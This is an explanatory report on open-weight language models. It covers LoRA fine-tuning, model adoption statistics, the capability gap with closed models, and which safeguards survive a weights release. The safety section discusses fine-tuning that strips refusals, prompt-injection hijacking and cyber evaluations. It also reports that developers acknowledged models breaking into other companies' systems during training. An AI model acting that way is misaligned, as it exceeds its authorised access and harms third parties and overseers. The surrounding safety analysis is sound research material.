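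LoRA saves less computation than memory. For a square weight matrix W of width N, a training step normally takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to the previous layer and N² to calculate the update to W. LoRA skips the update to W but adds 6Nr multiplications for its own matrices, where r is their rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, the total is 67 per cent of the number needed without LoRA.

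After training, a developer can add the adapter BA to the original weights W, and the model then runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, a server can keep one copy of the original model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer.

Fine-tuning a recent model can be very cheap. The model card for *qwen3.6 27b lora 500k da20 t1t3 ep2*, an adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, lists 159 million trained parameters at rank 32. One pass over about 860 examples took 34 minutes on a single H100, or just over a dollar at $2 an hour.

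Bad Theory Labs' *BTL-3* is a more ambitious adapter for the same model, trained with reinforcement learning for coding and tool use. The adapter is 934 megabytes, while the model it modifies is about 54 gigabytes. BTL-3 solved 95 per cent of HumanEval's problems and 88 per cent of a run on the harder LiveCodeBench, but only 26 per cent of BigCodeBench-Hard. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, takes its strong results as a sign that LoRA is still useful in 2026. But the model card has no scores for Qwen3.6-27B without the adapter, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed.

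### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The most systematic comparison is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. The company, which sells a fine-tuning service built on LoRA, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for every setting. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. With that correction, it learned equally well from small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples. It fell behind in three situations:

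- **Too much data for the rank.** Learning slowed once the adapter had used up its capacity.
- **Large batches.** LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over many examples, whatever the rank.
- **Adapters on attention only.** An attention adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million. Adding attention to the feed-forward adapter brought no further gain.

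Attention-only adapters were the original recommendation, and the LLaMA-7B example above follows it, so older comparisons may underrate the method.

Thinking Machines roughly estimates the capacity needed by assuming that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that memorising a text takes about 1 bit per token. This overstates the need, because useful learning takes less capacity than memorisation. By this estimate, the 52.8 million tokens used for Arete-27B would need 26 million parameters. An adapter the size of BTL-3's has almost nine times as many, so Nous probably could have used LoRA. The 60 billion tokens used for Hermes 4 would need 30 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model has.

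Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity than supervised fine-tuning, because an attempt of several thousand tokens yields only one score. In one experiment, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provided about 320,000 bits of information, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. As expected from this estimate, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Cursor nevertheless updated all of Kimi's weights for Composer 2, and nobody has published a comparison of the two methods for a run of that size.

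Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found a similar pattern on a practical task, writing notes of medical consultations. Ranks of 8 and above kept pace with full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

Other researchers still see a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Tastan's *LoFT* presents a version of LoRA that makes the optimiser's running averages follow those of full fine-tuning, and reports that it consistently outperforms standard LoRA. Differences in learning rate and choice of layers could explain part of the disagreement.

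### How the original design limits adaptation

**Vocabulary.** Yong and colleagues needed no new tokens for their languages, because BLOOM's tokeniser can represent any script. LLaMA's can too, but it breaks Chinese into many small pieces. In 2023, the developers of Chinese-LLaMA therefore enlarged LLaMA's vocabulary from 32,000 to 49,953 entries. The new rows of the 7B model's embedding and output matrices hold 147 million parameters, 35 times as many as the rank-8 adapter above, and all of them must be learned from the new text.

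One program usually generates the model's attempts, and another trains the model on them. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny rounding differences between the two programs can send the same token to different experts, so the training program corrects weights that did not produce the attempt. To prevent this, Cursor records the router's choices during generation and replays them in training.

Adapters also grow with the number of experts. In Kimi K3, a rank-1 adapter for one expert has about 20,000 parameters, but 896 experts in each of 92 layers bring the total to 1.6 billion. In a smaller Qwen model, Thinking Machines kept the adapter's size in proportion by dividing the rank by the number of experts each token uses.

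**Hybrid layers.** LoRA software finds the matrices to adapt by name, and the names differ between kinds of layer. Of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, 48 use Gated DeltaNet and have matrices that ordinary attention lacks. BTL-3 adapts both kinds of layer, and its file size matches 233 million four-byte parameters. The cheaper adapter has the same rank but only 159 million parameters. Adapting the feed-forward networks in all 64 layers and the attention matrices in the other 16 would take exactly that many, so this adapter appears to leave the DeltaNet matrices unchanged. If Thinking Machines' results on attention also hold for linear layers, the omission does little harm.

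**Prediction modules.** Some models speed up generation with extra layers that predict several tokens ahead for the main network to check. After fine-tuning, these predictions may no longer match the main network's. Nous switched these layers off when it trained Arete, while Cursor trained new ones for Composer 2.

A chat model keeps habits from its post-training, which a developer with a different aim may have to undo. Even a base model may have been trained on instructions and worked solutions late in pretraining. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main mathematics experiments because Qwen's pretraining data makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* reports that Arcee, an American developer, releases "true base" checkpoints, including one for its 400B / 13B Trinity Large, saved before any instruction data and before the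 final lowering of the learning rate. Cognition's results with Kimi show that a post-trained model can be a good starting point for a developer who wants to improve the skills it already has.

### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Training on a new task changes weights that older abilities also depend on, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. In 2024 Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics, then tested them on common-sense reasoning. Models trained with full fine-tuning improved more on the new subjects than those trained with LoRA, but lost more of their common-sense reasoning ability.

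LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke the trained weight matrices down into directions ranked by strength. LoRA had added strong new directions that barely resembled any in the original matrix, whereas full fine-tuning had not. Weakening these directions after training restored much of the model's performance on its original data and hardly affected the new task. The new directions also accumulated when the researchers fine-tuned a model on one task after another, so repeated rounds of LoRA may lose the advantage of a single round.

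Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2025 that reinforcement learning preserved a model's old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same score on a new task. In their tests, forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to change them less.

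The usual remedy is to mix earlier training data into the new data, but most outsiders cannot access the original data. Yong and colleagues could do something similar with BLOOMZ, the version of BLOOM fine-tuned on instructions, because its task collection is public. The most effective way they found to teach BLOOMZ a new language was to add that language to the collection and train on all of it.

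Developers often test a fine-tuned model too little to notice what it has lost. Nous cites only a few benchmarks when it describes Arete's abilities as unchanged, and every test on BTL-3's model card concerns code or tools. A fine-tuned model can also stop refusing harmful requests, which an ordinary benchmark would not reveal.

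## Which models people build on and how they compare with closed ones

Developers have published more derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen than of any other open-weight family. Hugging Face hosted over 170,000 of them by late November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a news report on the platform's autumn review. The summer edition counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Qwen had 2.6 times as many as Meta, which puts Meta at about 58,000.

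### What the counts include

A derivative is a model whose uploader names another model as its starting point. Making one can take weeks of training or a few minutes of file conversion. The starting point can itself be a copy of another developer's model. For example, the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer figures was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune builds, many of them of Qwen models.

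The number of derivatives attributed to a model family depends heavily on the counting rule. Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Qwen team claims over 300,000. Comparisons between families therefore make sense only within one count. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and still shows Qwen's share growing throughout 2025, so abandoned uploads do not explain its lead. No count includes models that companies fine-tune and keep private.

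Download figures show how far Meta has fallen. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run site, gives Qwen half of all language-model downloads and Meta 5 per cent, down from 30. The site is a weak source, but Hugging Face's summer figures roughly agree with it. Zhang reports 227 million downloads for Meta and 418 million for Google over six months, and 腾讯科技 gives 2.045 billion for Qwen. If those figures cover the same period and Qwen's downloads were half the total, Meta's share was about 5.5 per cent. (Zhang puts Qwen above 3 billion, which would lower Meta's share to less than 4 per cent.)

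A download is a request for a model's files, and many of these requests are automated. Test systems and servers often fetch a model again each time they start, and Hugging Face acknowledges that this inflates the figures for small models. In the first seven months of 2026, it recorded 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into vectors for search. That is over 7 million downloads a day, but the model has only 5,156 likes.

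Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. Many of the small models are search or classification tools rather than chat models, and there are far more small models than large ones. The ATOM Project, which tracks open models, corrects for this difference in numbers by comparing only the most popular models in each size class. By its measure, which Hugging Face cites, the median model among the leaders with 1 to 9 billion parameters has only about four times as many downloads as the median among those above 100 billion.

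People also tend to use large models through a hosting company, which can download the weights once and serve millions of requests. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests on to many developers' models, and customers who want only Claude or GPT can go straight to Anthropic or OpenAI, so its figures probably overstate the open share. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled almost a third of June's AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web applications.

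### American releases built on Chinese models

From January to July 2026, most of the models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were adaptations of Chinese ones. 腾讯科技 lists fine-tuning, quantisation, format conversion and tuning for particular chips among the types of adaptation. AMD alone uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model of that size. Some of these adaptations therefore reflect chip makers preparing popular models for their own hardware, and they depend on those models less than a company that builds a product on them.

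People had few original American models to adapt in those months, mainly Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Arcee's Trinity Large. Muse Spark Open, Marin's 535B model and Amazon's Ergo have come out since, so the proportion may be different in 2027.

### Why developers choose a particular base model

No published survey asks developers directly why they picked Qwen over Llama or Gemma, so the reasons have to come from indirect evidence.

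The range of sizes a family offers probably matters most. A team with one graphics card can fine-tune a small Qwen model, but few teams can train a trillion-parameter Kimi model. In 2026, models above 70 billion parameters accounted for nearly all of MiniMax's downloads, 88 per cent of Moonshot's and 55 per cent of DeepSeek's. These families are prominent on hosted services but offer little to someone with modest hardware.

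Model families that are already popular get more tool support. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, almost twice as often as Gemma's and more than five times as often as Llama's. Volunteers make most of these files, and they start with the models that others request. Developers who pick Qwen then find more guides, adapters and tested settings, which attracts more developers.

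Large Chinese models are much more likely than American ones to have permissive licences. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026, 59 per cent use Apache 2.0 and 22 per cent MIT. Of comparable American models, only 29 per cent use either licence, while 41 per cent have custom terms and 30 per cent state no licence, which leaves companies unsure whether they may use the model. A permissive licence helps but is not essential, since Llama has about 32,000 derivatives despite its custom terms. Disclosing training data seems to matter even less. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

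Hugging Face observes that people mostly use models from their own region, often because those models represent their languages best. Qwen covers many languages, which may help it outside China as well.

High-quality models attract attention, but attention is a poor guide to lasting use. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the platform. However, only one model is among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded of 2026, and none of the 25 most downloaded was released this year.

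In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and 50 per cent used both. Asked about the difficulties of open models, 27 per cent named computing costs, 26 per cent security or compliance, 24 per cent maintenance, 23 per cent deployment and only 17 per cent poor performance. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tools rather than capability. The answers support that view, but they come from people who had tried open models, so they exclude developers who thought the models too weak to try.

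### Three ways to measure the gap

Raschka measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

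The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the lag does not seem to be shrinking steadily. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line on a related index and predicted, half in jest, that open models would reach parity on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

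A lag in days also doesn't show how much the closed models have since improved. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Kimi led Ergo by only 14. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) makes the same point about GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open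 model as having caught up if it beat that date's leading model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6 trailed closed models in both time and score. It came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points above Kimi K2.6.

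Hugging Face's autumn review gives a gap of two to five months between the dates when leading open and closed models reached similar scores. It uses a combined leaderboard by AI World, which publishes industry data. All three results are close, but they do not independently confirm one another because they rely largely on public benchmarks.

### Reasons to think the gap is larger

The measurements include only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI adds that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. The figures therefore understate the gap between the laboratories, although this does not matter to a company choosing between models it can use.

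Training aimed at well-known tests is a more serious problem for users. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight with private questions. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The comparison has only about 110 data points, and the private tests may cover harder skills. Still, Epoch AI also finds that open models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, and considers it plausible that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for public ones.

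Trends over several years are even less certain. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so no fixed set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from every era. On a test designed for 2026 models, those from 2023 all score near the bottom, and small differences between them mean little.

The gap also varies by task. These results come from Mozilla and from 凤凰网's account of the autumn review:

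| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 (Kimi K3) | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 69% (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) | 70% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 81.2 (Kimi K3) | 86.6 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens | 41% (DeepSeek V4, larger version) | 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
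| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 13% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The last row compares one of DeepSeek's smaller models with a closed flagship, which exaggerates the difference. But most of the other open models tested scored below 10 per cent. In expert office work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer its answer about 63 per cent of the time. Open models are ahead in some areas, such as building web pages, where Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking based on developers' blind votes.

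Researchers have compared open and closed models most closely on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

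### Comparison by price

People paying for a model may care more about value for money than about the highest score. On DeepSWE, a task cost $3.99 on average with GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Claude Fable 5. The two models solved nearly the same share of tasks, at about $5.80 per solved task for GLM and $19.20 for Claude.

The saving is larger in list prices than in cost per solved task. A million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5, about 11 times the $4.40 charged for GLM-5.2, while the cost per solved task differs by a factor of 3.3. The two comparisons use different GLM versions, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens a model reads and writes, which list prices don't include. Low prices may also not last. DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

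The gap nearly disappears when open models are compared with the smaller closed models, which a buyer with a small budget would also consider. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 148.7, and the open model GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 a month later. Many companies use more than one model, sending simple requests to a cheap one and difficult requests to an expensive one.

### How much size matters within a family

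Epoch AI includes two sizes of Qwen3.5 in its index and treats them as the same models as Alibaba's hosted versions. The table compares them with pairs of models from three families released in 2023, including Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | 7B: 106.5 | 14B: 112.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 13B: 105.3 | 70B: 113.1 | 7.9 |
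| Yi (2023) | 6B: 104.1 | 34B: 117.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 35B / 3B: 144.9 | 397B / 17B: 146.1 | 1.2 |

The larger Qwen3.5 has eleven times as many parameters as the smaller, yet the difference between their index scores is well within the margin of error. The similarity would be partly explained if Alibaba again trained the smaller model partly on a larger one's outputs, as it did with Qwen3. Averaging many benchmarks can also hide a particular weakness, such as poorer recall of facts.

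The smaller model in this pair is still fairly large, and accuracy can fall quickly below that size. For example, among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, the 1.5B version solved less than half as many competition problems as the 32B version. Across all families, Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader.

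Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days therefore applies to people who can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters or pay a host to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best closed models of up to a year earlier.

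## What release does to safety measures

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block some of them and change the model at any time. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this with that copy, even if the model is about as capable as a closed one from a few months earlier.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A developer can build some safeguards into the weights by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data or by training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards depend on whoever hosts the model. The host can filter each prompt and answer, verify customers' identities, monitor for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model.

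| Safeguard | Where it is | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Weights | The gap in the model's knowledge remains, though a user can supply the missing text |
| Refusal training | Weights | Remains in the original files |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Host | Work only if the user runs them |
| Account checks and bans | Host | None |
| Monitoring for misuse | Host | None |
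| Later fixes | Host | Reach only people who download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Host | Stops new downloads from the developer, but existing copies still work |

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards trained into a model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Some developers also publish separate filter models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. Anyone who runs the main model can leave the filter out, so it will not stop a determined attacker. It can still prevent accidents, and a company that builds a product on the model does not have to write its own filter.

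Many people use large open models through a hosting company, which can run filters and check accounts as OpenAI or Anthropic does. Releasing the weights makes these measures optional, because a customer turned away by one host can try another or run the model privately.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss models, the larger of which had more than 3 million downloads a month. The developer of an open-weight model can take the files down, which slows their spread, or publish a safer replacement and hope that people switch, but copies already downloaded keep working, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked.

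The same permanence is useful to people who rely on a model, since no provider can change or retire the copy they have tested.

### How much a release adds

How much this loss of control matters depends on what people can already do without the model. Someone planning a cyberattack can also use search engines, published tools, closed models and earlier open models. The marginal risk of a release is the risk the new model adds beyond these resources. By this reasoning, a model that only repeats textbooks adds almost no risk, even if its answers sound alarming.

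The result depends heavily on the comparison. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-5.5, a closed model already on sale, scored 40.7 per cent. Judged by capability alone, GLM-5.2 added nothing to what was already available. But CAISI tested GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face, so an attacker might get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is the weaker model.

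Comparing each release only with the one before it can also hide a gradual build-up of risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A fixed threshold helps to avoid this. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The case for caution grows stronger as models become more capable. In 2025, OpenAI began treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two closed models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. If open models stay months behind, they will reach these levels too, and a developer who has misjudged the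 danger cannot recall the weights after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore favours openness where people can manage the risks responsibly, along with investment in public readiness.

One reply is that open models lag behind the strongest closed ones, so people who protect networks can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model. This works only if defenders use that time, and the lag in cyber capability had shrunk by mid-2026, according to the UK institute's measure.

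Another reply is that keeping the weights private does not make a model safe. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Casper and colleagues think that some models could enable serious misuse if released, others would concentrate too much power if kept closed, and still others would be dangerous either way. If they are right, no general rule about release can replace testing each model.

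### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger version could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled adversary who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High", and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

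| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments) | Worse | Significantly better |
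| Four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

In cybersecurity, the modified model also did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

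OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the other models did not get the same extra training and could presumably have improved too. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the SecureBio tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which had come out too late. The study was still unusually thorough, since earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of what an altered version could do.

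### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI published an evaluation of the DeepSeek models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the evaluation compared them with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 measures. The American models did better on most, and the DeepSeek models had security weaknesses and gave censored answers. That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then.

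The 2026 tests focus on cyberattacks. The UK institute uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the larger DeepSeek V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek did worse than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full run with DeepSeek cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for the lower success rate.

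*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the model's weights. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24. (CAISI had measured 21.4 for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, so a few points can come from the test's set-up.) K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

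On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3 can therefore complete such an attack, but one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody defends it and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

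*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private tester Irregular, reports that K3 performed strongly on bounded technical tasks and was particularly good at extending partial access into a complete attack.

Tests of the original weights do not cover the models other developers make from them. When Cognition trained SWE-2.1 from Kimi K3, for example, the new model's hacking ability rose as a side effect.

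The governments also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten exploit-development tasks with no stated harmful purpose. Security researchers also develop exploits for legitimate work, so a model cannot easily identify which of these requests are malicious. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

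GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads for its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. This kind of safeguard should be more likely than most to stay in place after release, because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it.

### What the developers report

Casper and colleagues looked at the safety measures described in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. The table shows the eight best-known families.

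| Family | Filtering training data for safety | Testing versions that someone has altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | A paragraph | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | A section | No mention |
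| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | No mention |

None of the ten mentions training meant to resist tampering, release in stages, or ways to trace copies of the model. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have taken measures they didn't report, and they did not judge the quality of what each developer wrote. Some of the filtering applies to later training stages, where it probably offers less lasting protection than in pretraining.

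Zhipu still published little about safety in 2026. CAISI notes that the company reported coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Zhipu later decided to sell access to GLM-5.4 before publishing the weights. This is in effect a staged release, which gives a developer time to observe misuse before it loses control of the model. Developers have little commercial reason to do more, since customers rarely choose a model for its resistance to tampering.

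### Keeping dangerous subjects out of pretraining

Refusal training teaches a model not to share knowledge that it has. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge, which leaves less for anyone to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their full filter works in three steps:

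1. A program searches every document for words from a list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 texts on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain dangerous material.
3. The program discards the documents that score above a threshold.

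For the main stage of pretraining, the researchers discarded every document that contained enough of the listed words, about 8 per cent of the total, without using the classifier. For the final stage, they tried both the word list alone, which removed 9.4 per cent of the documents, and the word list followed by the classifier, which removed 5.0 per cent. The classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

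The team trained several models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, so differences between them should come mainly from the filtering. To measure knowledge, the researchers tested the models on harmless biology that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a second version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

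On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss in subjects unrelated to biology. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. That was more than ten times as much training as existing defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, so an honest developer is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

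These are strong results for a model of this size, but the method has several limits:

- **Supplied text.** The filtered models could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might if the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search engine could find the passage without the model. That is less reassuring if understanding the passage is the hard part.
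- **Persistence.** The 300 million tokens equal only about one part in 1,800 of the models' training data, and a determined adversary could use more. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of training steps can be cheap.
- **Choice of subject.** Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for general behaviour such as toxic language, or for some very narrow topics. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so removing it would make the model less useful to both.
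- **Scale.** The models were much smaller and less capable than the leading open ones. Nobody knows whether a larger model could work out the missing facts from related texts.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in biological capability. A model can learn a subject from half the texts about it, so this finding is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. But it means that a model card's mention of "filtered data" is weak evidence of protection.

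*Deep Ignorance* also tested circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes text on a chosen subject, on the filtered models. It stopped them from using supplied passages, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone, although no combination withstood every attack. Teaching models false information about dangerous biology brought no clear benefit. The false texts often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because they made biological terms familiar.

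### Safety research that needs the weights

Open weights let outsiders audit a model without its developer's help. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Zhipu could neither see the test questions nor adjust the model during the tests. CAISI also reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its set-up. With closed models, an auditor usually depends on the developer for access, and customers cannot switch off the safeguards around the model to measure what it can do without them.

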